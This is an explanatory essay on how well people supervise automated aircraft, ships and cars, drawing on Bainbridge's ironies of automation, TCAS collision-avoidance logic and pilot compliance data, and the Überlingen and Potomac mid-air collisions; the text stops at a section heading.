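# Human supervision of automated aircraft, ships and cars: what collision warnings and accidents show

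## The question and the terms it needs

Airliners, ships and a growing share of cars carry equipment that steers, holds speed or warns of a collision. In most of them, a person remains responsible for the vehicle and must watch the equipment as it works and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers count on that person as a safety layer, one of several barriers that each stop some of the accidents the others let through. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have argued for some forty years about how much safety that layer adds.

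Automation may make people inattentive, so the person assigned to supervise a machine may not actually be supervising it. Young and Stanton's *To automate or not to automate* (2023) quotes the psychologist Peter Hancock as saying that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required". The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"* (2026) reports that the container ship Solong was on autopilot when it ran into an anchored tanker off the English coast in March 2025, and that its captain, alone on the bridge, had turned off the alarm that checks whether anyone there is alert.

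The claim that supervisors stop paying attention is often made alongside another, that a machine with nobody watching it is as deadly as an inattentive person. Either claim can be true without the other, because the danger of an unsupervised machine depends on how often it fails, not on how well people supervise.

### Who controls and who watches

Comparisons between cars, ships and aircraft easily mix up four arrangements. In the first two, a person has sole control and is either paying attention or is asleep, distracted or looking elsewhere. In the third, supervised automation, a machine does the work while a person has the duty to watch it and step in. In the fourth, unsupervised automation, a machine does the work and nobody is in a position to correct it in time. If the person supervising a machine stops paying attention, supervised automation may become unsupervised without anyone deciding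 that it should.

That can happen even when everyone is awake. In July 2024 the second mate of the tanker Hafnia Nile, who was in charge of the watch, went behind the chartroom curtain to prepare two reports that could have waited a day. He came back about a minute before his ship struck an anchored tanker, as The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026) recounts from the official investigation. A seaman was still in the wheelhouse, so anyone who only counted the people there would have thought someone was supervising.

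Machines also differ in how much they do. A collision warning system watches for likely collisions and alerts the person in control, who must then act. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners, also tells the pilots to climb or descend, though they normally still fly the manoeuvre themselves. Slides from the National Academies class TCAS as advice on what to do, one stage short of the autopilot, which carries out the action. With an autopilot, the machine controls the aircraft while the person watches, and in a driverless car the person does neither.

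For cars the usual vocabulary comes from an engineering standards body, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation: the person drives, with warnings or momentary help at most.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system does both while the driver supervises.
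- Level 3, conditional automation: the car drives itself in set conditions, and the person must take over when it requests this.
- Level 4, high automation: the car drives itself in set conditions and never requires a takeover.
- Level 5, full automation: the car drives itself in all conditions.

Under the public chart from SAE International (2021), the driver must supervise constantly up to Level 2, and counts as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the difficulty shifts to the takeover, the change from machine to human control, because a person who has stopped driving needs time to start again.

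These levels describe the role that a system's design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed still has the driver's role. Likewise, a Level 2 system remains at Level 2 when its driver is asleep, so the level alone doesn't indicate whether anyone is watching. Warnings and automatic emergency braking fall outside the scale proper because they do none of the driving on a sustained basis. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that the scale is still the most widely used, that its users often find it unclear, and that it is hard to propose a clearly better replacement.

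### What "as deadly" would have to mean

To compare how deadly two arrangements are, we need a rate for each, and we have to choose the unit, such as miles, flights or hours. Every flight has one take-off and one landing whatever its length, so a rate per mile makes long flights look safer than a rate per flight does. Hours suit the study of supervision best, because attention fades with time on watch. We also have to choose which event to count. People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that a new system may run for years before we can tell whether a low count reflects safety or luck. Crashes are more common, but a count of them includes both scraped bumpers and wrecks.

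The choice of comparison group also matters. The average for human drivers includes alert people and people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, so a machine could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver on the same road. Young and Stanton report that the standard case for early automation is that automated cars will have accidents, but fewer than distracted human drivers have. They cite a 2017 modelling exercise which projected that cars only slightly safer than people would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but they say it is debatable whether such figures allow for how automation affects the people who supervise it.

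### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of those effects is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. It is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

She began with the designers, who may automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

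Taking over requires skill at the controls, and that skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, overshooting the target and then correcting. Something is usually wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so the job demands more skill than routine operation.

It also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting on the plant and seeing the result, which someone monitoring it seldom does, and they best recall what they use often. The second is a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little information.

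Bainbridge used vigilance experiments to argue that operators cannot be relied on just to watch and call for help. The experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

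Bainbridge's remaining premise is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task, she argued, the person monitoring the computer now has "an impossible task". She concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone in active control could do well. One consequence is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on training.

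The paper is an argument with few measurements of its own, and it applies better to some vehicles than others. Its half-hour limit is for a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas a busy road gives a driver more to watch, though not necessarily more to do. Bainbridge also stressed the importance of time. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and causes little loss, which is often the case for a car but not for an aircraft in flight. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

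She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of her paper, takes this further and treats human variability as an asset that training, procedures and automation all depend on. If that is right, removing the supervisor loses a benefit that a count of missed failures does not measure.

### Two layers that are not independent

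As an invented example, suppose that the automation makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of these errors. The supervisor misses one error in ten, which gives one accident per 100,000 hours. More generally, the accident rate is *f* × (1 − *c*), where *f* is the number of dangerous errors per hour and *c* is the share that the supervisor catches.

If engineers now make the automation ten times more reliable and the supervisor still catches the same share of errors, accidents would fall to one per 1,000,000 hours. But if the supervisor, with so little to do, catches only half of the errors, there would be one accident per 200,000 hours, which is half the original rate.

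| Automation errs once in | Supervisor catches | One accident per |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 100,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 1,000,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 50% | 200,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 0% | 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 99% | 1,000,000 hours |

The catch rate may fall because errors become so rare. Someone who supervises for 2,000 hours a year would meet an error from the original machine every five years on average, and one from the improved machine every fifty, which is longer than most careers. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the general pattern an automation conundrum, in which operators of a more reliable system know less about the situation and are less likely to manage a takeover. Others compare it to a lumberjack's trees, which fall harder the taller they are. According to the summary of that work in *Towards a Theory on Process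 Automation Effects* (2025), more automation improves routine performance but weakens both monitoring and the response to failures. Laboratory experiments are consistent with this, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that some researchers use the word "complacency" for this rise in missed failures as reliability increases.

MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) records that the American aviation reporting system defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, which sounds like a judgment of character. It is more useful to define automation complacency narrowly, as checking a machine less often than its actual failure rate warrants. Someone who checks a better machine less often may be allocating attention sensibly, but the catch rate can still fall.

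The share of errors a supervisor catches can also fall without any dramatic lapse. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and still have the skill to correct it. Slides hosted by NASA identify these as the three points where breakdowns occur. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the supervisor catches about 91 per cent of errors. If each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the supervisor catches about 51 per cent.

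The starting figure of 90 per cent is similar to one used in industry. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance on control systems that safety calculations typically assume an operator fails to take the correct action once in every ten demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, once in a hundred may be achievable. These are planning conventions for plants where an alarm usually calls the operator to act, not measurements of people watching an autopilot. A supervisor who has to spot the failure unaided could well do worse.

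Multiplying the two figures is valid only if they are independent, meaning that a change in one does not change the other. Engineers combine layers of protection in the same way, and the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, warned that this method requires all the layers to be independent. It called demonstrating this for a human operator "problematic", for instance because the operator may rely on the same sensor as the control system. If that sensor is wrong, both layers fail together. Automation errors also tend to occur in situations that are hard for the automation, rather than at random, and some of those situations are hard for people too. An average catch rate from easy cases therefore overstates the protection in difficult ones.

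The bottom row of the table shows how better automation could make the whole system less safe. A supervisor who catches 99 per cent of a mediocre machine's errors has one accident per 1,000,000 hours. If the replacement machine makes a tenth as many errors but the supervisor catches only 50 per cent of them, accidents become five times as frequent. Accidents increase whenever the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

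Young and Stanton conclude from this kind of dependence that either a person or a machine should control a task. They argue that designers should hold automation back until it can take over completely "with perfect reliability", and until then use the same sensors to inform and warn the person in control. They call this the cliff-edge principle. It holds automation to a standard that no human driver, pilot or ship's officer meets. A falling catch rate alone does not establish the principle, because in the example even the half-attentive supervisor halves the improved machine's accidents, as long as the supervisor's own interventions cause none. The principle also requires that an attentive person with good warnings have fewer accidents than a machine with a poor supervisor, which may be true in a cockpit but not in a car.

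## Collision warnings in airliners and whether pilots obey them

Young and Stanton would keep a person in control, with a machine to warn of danger, until automation is perfect. Airliners have guarded against mid-air collisions this way for decades. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a last barrier in case they or the pilots make a mistake.

TCAS is a useful test of the human part of the system because pilots, unlike Bainbridge's operators, do not have to keep watch for a rare event, which is the part of the job that people do worst. The equipment detects the threat, and the pilots have to carry out one short, practised manoeuvre. Radar and flight recorders preserve what each crew did, so the evidence does not rest on memory alone.

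### How TCAS detects a conflict

TCAS sends out a radio interrogation about once a second. The transponder of any nearby aircraft, the same unit that identifies it to ground radar, replies automatically. Radio waves travel at a known speed, so TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply, which also includes the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

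TCAS uses successive transponder replies to measure how quickly the distance between two aircraft is shrinking. It divides the distance by this closing speed to estimate the time left until they are closest. Two airliners that meet head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At cruising altitude, the threshold for a resolution advisory (RA) is 35 seconds, which these two reach at 8.75 nautical miles apart.

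This sum fails when aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.58 nautical miles, and a slight turn by either aircraft could use up that margin at once. TCAS therefore uses a corrected time:

*t* = (*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *v*

Here *r* is the distance, *v* is the closing speed and *D* is a fixed distance that grows with altitude. With *D* at 1.1 nautical miles, the slow pair triggers the RA at 1.43 nautical miles instead of 0.58. The head-on pair triggers it at 8.89 instead of 8.75, about half a second earlier, so the correction matters only when the aircraft are closing slowly.

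According to slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the aircraft must also meet a vertical test before TCAS issues an RA. TCAS estimates the time until they reach the same altitude or, if neither is climbing or descending, compares their height difference with a fixed limit. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, and TCAS issues no RAs close to the ground, which is relevant to the Potomac collision of 2025.

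The crew normally hears a traffic advisory first, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready but doesn't call for a manoeuvre. If the danger persists, the RA follows. TCAS chooses its direction by projecting how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each give, aiming for at least 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages over the transponder link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, a rule based on the transponders' addresses determines which one changes. TCAS then rechecks every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

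The design also assumes that pilots respond in a standard way. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the international standard as a reaction within five seconds, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. From level flight, a pilot who meets this standard takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the 1,500 feet per minute that a typical climb or descend instruction requires. In 35 seconds, the aircraft moves about 710 feet up or down. If both crews respond this way, they end up about 1,400 feet apart. A pilot who manages only half the required rate still gains about 365 feet, and each extra second of delay reduces a standard response's gain by 25 feet. A poor response, or a good response by only one crew, can therefore still prevent a collision.

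Many RAs occur when the aircraft are not going to collide. Controllers routinely clear one aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below another. If the climbing aircraft approaches that level fast, TCAS predicts a conflict, because its calculation doesn't include the pilots' intention to level off, and it issues a "Level Off" instruction. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, call this a common scenario in Europe's crowded airspace. A crew already planning to level off may regard such an RA as a nuisance alert.

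### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots aboard and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers and nine crew were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided near the town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

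| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller begins an order to descend |
| 36 | RA to descend | Crew starts to descend; RA to climb |
| 34 | Crew disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | RA to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | |
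| 8 | | RA to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew was paying attention to the other aircraft. For more than a minute and a half before the traffic advisory, everyone in the cockpit except the flight engineer had been discussing the aircraft on the TCAS display and trying to work out its position and height. Then the controller told them to descend, and they began to do so in the same second that the RA to climb arrived. To obey it, they would have had to reverse a manoeuvre that the controller had just ordered as urgent.

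Three seconds after the RA, the copilot objected that TCAS was calling for a climb. He was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from steepening. The controller then repeated his order to descend, and two seconds later the pilot pushed forward again. When the RA to climb faster came, the copilot pointed out the conflict again.

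Looking out of the window did not help. The controller told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually approaching from the left, where the copilot had located it. Visibility was ten kilometres or more, but the night was dark.

The Boeing's crew followed its RA, even though the copilot had gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit just before the first alert. Descending at the initial rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the Boeing would have been roughly 700 feet below 36,000 feet when the paths crossed. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the aircraft would probably have passed safely. The Tupolev crew's response was worse than no response because it removed the vertical separation that the Boeing's crew had created.

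At the control centre, one controller was working alone while his colleague rested. BFU found that management had tolerated this arrangement for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar screen and the centre's main telephone lines. He did not notice in time that the two aircraft were converging, and when he ordered the descent he could no longer guarantee the required separation. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

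TCAS was meant to cover this kind of lapse, and it worked technically. The two units coordinated compatible manoeuvres and issued them 36 seconds before the collision. But the safeguards were not independent, because the controller and TCAS both had to act through the same pilots, and neither the controller nor the ground equipment took account of what the RA required. When the controller's instruction conflicted with the RA, the pilots had to decide which to trust. BFU found the international, national and manufacturers' rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. It listed the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a systemic cause, alongside the staffing at Zurich.

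Pilots are now explicitly required to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*. The guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, follows the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation. Pilots must also disconnect the autopilot to fly the RA, and tell the controller about any RA that takes them off their clearance.

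Crews still sometimes disobey RAs despite the rule. In June 2011, a business jet over Switzerland received an RA to climb, but its crew followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed 0.6 nautical miles from an Airbus A319, within 50 feet of its altitude, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow the RA, and investigators could not explain why they hadn't. The article *TCAS RA Survey* describes this case and an encounter between two Boeing 757s in November 2011. One crew kept descending against its RA and reported that it could see the other aircraft throughout. The second crew had already descended in response to its own RA, and TCAS had to reverse that instruction to a climb.

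Engineers also changed the equipment. The FAA's introduction to TCAS version 7.1 describes better logic for reversing an RA when two aircraft chase each other vertically, as the Boeing and the Tupolev did. Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that monitoring had found many cases in which pilots heard the old phrase and increased their climb or descent when they should have reduced it. The old wording was causing part of the non-compliance, and changing it was easier than improving pilots' performance.

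### What radar shows about a year of advisories

Accidents and near misses cannot show how often pilots obey, because ordinary cases are not investigated. To find out, Michalski and Drozdowski, at the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, analysed twelve months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace over western and central Europe. When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder sends a message about it to the ground, so they could match each instruction with what the aircraft did next.

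They found 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters. Drozdowski and Michalski had put the frequency at one RA for every 6,567 flight hours, using a slightly different count from the study's first edition. At that rate, a pilot who flies 850 hours a year, close to what the Boeing's captain had flown in the year before the Überlingen collision, would get one about every eight years.

The analysts discarded resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted less than eight seconds, since the pilot might have had no chance to respond. Of the 1,176 that remained, they could not score 144 because the radar messages did not contain the vertical speed limit that the pilot had to respect. For the other 1,032, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with fixed targets. They counted a climb RA as followed if the aircraft was climbing at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute. They classed a rate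 from zero to 1,200 as too weak and a continued descent as opposite (Drozdowski, 2020, slides for *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*).

| First RA | Number scored | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 58% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 5% |
| Level off from a descent | 353 | 42% | 12% | 41% | 6% |
| Level off from a climb | 406 | 44% | 10% | 43% | 4% |
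| All types | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |

The total includes three instructions to maintain vertical speed. The often-quoted compliance rate of 38 per cent covers every type of instruction the analysts could score, and almost three-quarters of those instructions were to level off. Pilots followed less than a quarter of the instructions to climb or descend.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, called the trend alarming and repeated the finding that 34 per cent of manoeuvres went the wrong way. That figure may include some correct responses. An aircraft might be descending at 1,500 feet per minute when an RA to climb arrives. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g*, exactly as the standard assumes, the vertical speed changes by about 1,450 feet per minute in the three seconds left before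 the eight-second mark. The aircraft is then still descending slightly, so the fixed targets would class the response as opposite.

The Boeing's crew at Überlingen would probably have failed the same standard. Their aircraft took about 14 seconds from the RA to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If the descent built up evenly, the rate was about 750 feet per minute after eight seconds, which is too weak.

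After critics raised this problem, Michalski and Drozdowski scored the recordings again with a second method. They allowed crews five seconds to react, then checked whether the vertical speed was changing in the right direction at about the expected rate. They counted a response as opposite only if the vertical speed had moved the wrong way since the RA. Among 894 RAs, 55 per cent of crews were following the instruction after eight seconds, and 31 per cent were responding in the right direction but too weakly. Another 9 per cent made no response that the radar could detect, 4 per cent responded too strongly, and 1 per cent (nine crews) went the wrong way.

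The choice of method matters because it would be far more serious if a third of pilots flew towards the other aircraft than if one in a hundred did. The analysts think the fixed targets probably count too many responses as opposite, though they want airborne recordings to confirm it. The individual cases they examined support this view. Most of the "opposite" responses to Level Off instructions came from aircraft with a high vertical speed whose pilots levelled off late. In one case, the crew complied more than 20 seconds after the RA and still passed 952 feet from the other aircraft. When the analysts waited until 12 seconds to apply the same fixed targets, the opposite share fell from 34 to 17 per cent and the share followed rose to 55 per cent.

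Compliance with RAs to climb or descend stayed low even when crews had more time to respond. At most about a third of crews followed them correctly, whichever method the analysts used. When an RA lasted at least 16 seconds, crews had met the fixed targets by then in only 14 per cent of climbs and 23 per cent of descents. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to an RA to climb after eight seconds, 13 no longer needed to because the RA ended, and none of the other 22 had begun to climb by 12 seconds. Of the 38 crews in level flight when they received an RA to climb or descend, 24 made no detectable response. That group is small and mixes airliners with business and military aircraft, but the 24 crews do not seem to have simply reacted a moment too late.

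Airline crews followed their RAs more often than average. By the second method, 59 per cent followed them and 30 per cent responded weakly, while for business aircraft 40 per cent followed them and 38 per cent responded weakly. The study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. Compliance was also low at high altitudes, which counts against the common belief that pilots disregard RAs mainly near airports, where they can see the other aircraft.

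Radar updates every four seconds and the messages carry no time stamp, so an RA may have started a few seconds before it was recorded. This error favours the pilots, because they may have had up to 11 seconds to respond when the analysts counted eight. Software on the ground also smooths the altitude readings, which can obscure a quick manoeuvre. The data cannot show why a crew did not comply, or whether it had a good reason.

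Compliance rates also leave out flights on which TCAS could not issue an RA. Over 14 days, the analysts checked the TCAS settings on 122,068 airline flights. On 0.6 per cent of them, the equipment was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs, most likely because the crew had selected the wrong setting. On another 1.4 per cent, it was off, broken or not installed.

### What pilots say they did

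Eurocontrol and IATA had also surveyed pilots about the five years to 2017, receiving 3,800 voluntary responses. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that 15 per cent of pilots who had experienced an RA had been involved in at least one that the crew did not follow. Some of these pilots had experienced several RAs, and the share of RAs not followed was about 11 per cent. A poster, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, instead gives 15 per cent as the share of RAs not followed, and says that in 45 per cent of those cases the reason was that the crew had seen the other aircraft.

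Part of the gap between the survey and the radar study, in which 62 per cent of responses fell short, comes from what each one measured. A pilot who levels off ten seconds late, or descends at 900 feet per minute instead of 1,500, will probably remember having followed the RA. By the second radar method, 90 per cent of crews moved in the right direction, whether correctly, weakly or too hard, and about 10 per cent did nothing or went the wrong way, which is close to the survey's 11 per cent. The match may be partly luck, since volunteers who answer a safety survey are not a random sample and people forget their errors. Even so, about one crew in ten probably does not obey, and several more in ten obey badly.

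Older figures, from about 800 European incidents, fall between these results. 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that about 8 per cent of crews did the opposite of what TCAS required and another 17 per cent climbed or descended too slowly or too quickly.

A failure rate of one response in ten also matches HSE's planning figure for plant operators, even though airline pilots are highly trained and TCAS gives them a spoken instruction for a specific manoeuvre.

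The survey classed pilots' reasons for not following an RA as potentially legitimate in about 38 per cent of cases, for instance because the RA ended before the crew could act, the ground was too close, or a more urgent alert was sounding. In most of the other cases, pilots saw another aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye, which guidance does not accept as a reason. The pilots' association told FlightGlobal that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the TCAS display. The other aircraft may also manoeuvre in response to its own RA, on the assumption that the first crew will follow its RA.

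These pilots noticed the alert but followed their own judgement instead, so more alertness would not change their behaviour, though training might. The survey found that pilots reacted better in real events if their simulator sessions had presented RAs without warning. It also found that training covered some of the harder manoeuvres, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time.

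### How much protection is left

TCAS can still prevent most collisions even though pilots often follow its warnings poorly. Its effect is usually measured by the risk ratio, which is the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the risk without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a statistical model of American air traffic. When both crews responded to their resolution advisories, the risk ratio was 1.59 per cent for version 7.1, so TCAS removed more than 98 per cent of the risk. The ratio for the older version 7.0 was almost the same, at 1.61 per cent. Version 7.1 reduced the risk more than version 7.0 in every combination of equipment and pilot response, sometimes substantially, so its main gains came when one aircraft lacked working TCAS or a crew did not obey it.

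Not all real crews respond, but the simulation's best case and the radar data together allow a rough estimate. Suppose that both aircraft receive an RA, that each crew follows it with probability *p* independently of the other, and that a crew that does not follow it continues as before. Both crews then follow their RAs in *p*² of encounters, neither does in (1 − *p*)², and only one does in 2*p*(1 − *p*). A single response could be useless, as effective as two, or anywhere in between.

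| Who counts as following | *p* | Remaining risk if one response is as good as two | Remaining risk if one response is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only crews that responded correctly | 55% | 22% | 70% |
| Crews that responded correctly or weakly | 86% | 4% | 27% |

The earlier example suggests that the true risk is closer to the first of the two risk columns, since one textbook response moves an aircraft about 700 feet. If so, TCAS would remove between four-fifths and nearly all of the risk. These figures are illustrative bounds, not measured risk ratios, and some of the assumptions overstate the benefit of TCAS. In 84 per cent of the European encounters only one aircraft received an RA, so no second crew could compensate if the first did not respond. In those encounters the remaining risk can't fall below the share of crews who do not respond, which is 45 per cent on the stricter count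 and 14 per cent on the looser one.

Crews that manoeuvre in the wrong direction could affect the estimate more, because they can turn a safe encounter into a collision, as happened at Überlingen. If the true share of such responses is near 1 per cent, the effect on the total is small, but if it were near the 34 per cent given by the first radar method, the benefit could disappear. Such a high figure is implausible given that method's errors, and it would be hard to reconcile with Europe's record since 2002.

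Recorded miss distances also suggest that following a resolution advisory (RA) increases separation, though the samples are very small. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which aircraft passed less than 1,000 feet apart vertically and less than one nautical mile apart horizontally. For instructions to descend, scored with the second method, the average vertical distance was 393 feet in the five cases where crews followed the RA, 336 feet in the three with a weak response and 250 feet in the nine with no response. The one crew that went the wrong way passed the other aircraft with 69 feet of vertical separation. Level Off instructions showed no such pattern, probably because many of those aircraft would not have collided anyway.

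Most of the measured responses were to RAs issued when there was little or no danger, so the data cannot settle how pilots respond when the danger is serious. They may respond faster, or they may have learned from a career of harmless Level Off instructions that an RA can wait. The poor results for climb and descend RAs, which usually signal a more serious conflict, give little support to the idea that pilots respond faster in greater danger.

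### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

If the pilot's response is the weak point, engineers can automate it. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the flight director, the display that shows pilots what attitude to fly. When an RA occurs with the autopilot engaged, the autopilot flies the required vertical speed. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director guides them towards the same vertical speed. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot and take over at any point. Airbus put the function on its A380 and A350.

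A companion function is designed to reduce the number of RAs. When an aircraft nears its assigned level with traffic close by, the function reduces vertical speed earlier, so that TCAS does not treat a normal level-off as a conflict. Airbus presents the two functions as a response to Eurocontrol's findings, and says they bring fewer RAs in crowded airspace and better responses to those that remain. IATA advises pilots to achieve a similar effect themselves by keeping their vertical speed below 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude.

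Having the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre would remove the five-second reaction time, adding about 125 feet of vertical distance in the earlier example. The bigger gain would come in cases where crews do nothing or respond weakly, since an autopilot would not set the warning aside because of a controller's instruction or its own view of the traffic. At Überlingen, an engaged autopilot with this function would have begun a climb while the crew was still discussing what to do, unless they had overridden it.

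Measured evidence is harder to find. There is none in the radar study, because its 13 groups of aircraft do not include the A380 or A350, and it does not separate other Airbus aircraft with the function from those without. A fair test would compare recordings from the same type of aircraft flown with and without the function. Airlines may soon have the data for this, because IATA recommends the second of Eurocontrol's scoring methods and planned to add it in 2025 to the system its member airlines use to compare flight data.

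Automatic flying also changes the pilot's job from carrying out the RA to supervising it. In the survey, about 14 per cent of the RAs that crews did not follow involved nearby terrain, a higher-priority alert or the limits of the aircraft's performance. In those cases the crew may have been right not to obey. When the autopilot flies the RA, the pilot has to recognise such an exception and disconnect the autopilot within seconds, during a manoeuvre that is nearly always correct. Automatic emergency braking in cars and automatic ground avoidance in fighter aircraft involve the same trade-off. The trade-off is worthwhile if wrong RAs are much rarer than wrong responses, and the figures from Europe suggest that they are.

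## The Potomac collision of 2025

In the last minute or so before landing, TCAS still warns pilots of other aircraft but no longer tells them how to avoid a collision. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet at that stage of its flight collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The sequence below comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

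### The last two minutes

The jet, a CRJ700, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1, the airport's main runway. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, which would leave room for departures from runway 1. The captain reluctantly accepted. The jet then had to turn right, away from the line of arriving aircraft, and curve back to the left to approach from the southeast.

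The helicopter, a UH-60L Black Hawk, was following a published helicopter route south along the river. Its pilot was flying her annual evaluation with night vision goggles, while an instructor beside her handled the radio and a crew chief sat behind them.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Helicopter | Jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Points out the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away | Instructor reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves | |
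| 30 | | | Turns left towards runway 33 at 500 feet |
| 26 | Conflict alert starts in the tower | | |
| 20 | Asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight | | |
| 19 | | | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | Tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet | A press of the transmit switch blocks the instruction | |
| 15 | Approves visual separation again | Instructor again reports an aircraft in sight | |
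| 6 | | Instructor asks the pilot to come left | Levels its wings on final approach |
| 1 | | | Crew pulls the nose up |
| 0 | | Collision at 278 feet | Collision at 278 feet |

The helicopter's crew did not receive parts of two messages from the controller. In his first message, the controller said the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. Later, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which cut out the words "pass behind".

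The instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark from the south, and most traffic used runway 1 and would have stayed to the helicopter's right. When he asked the pilot to come left, he said he thought this was why the controller was asking about the jet. Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was on the left.

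### Why TCAS gave no instruction

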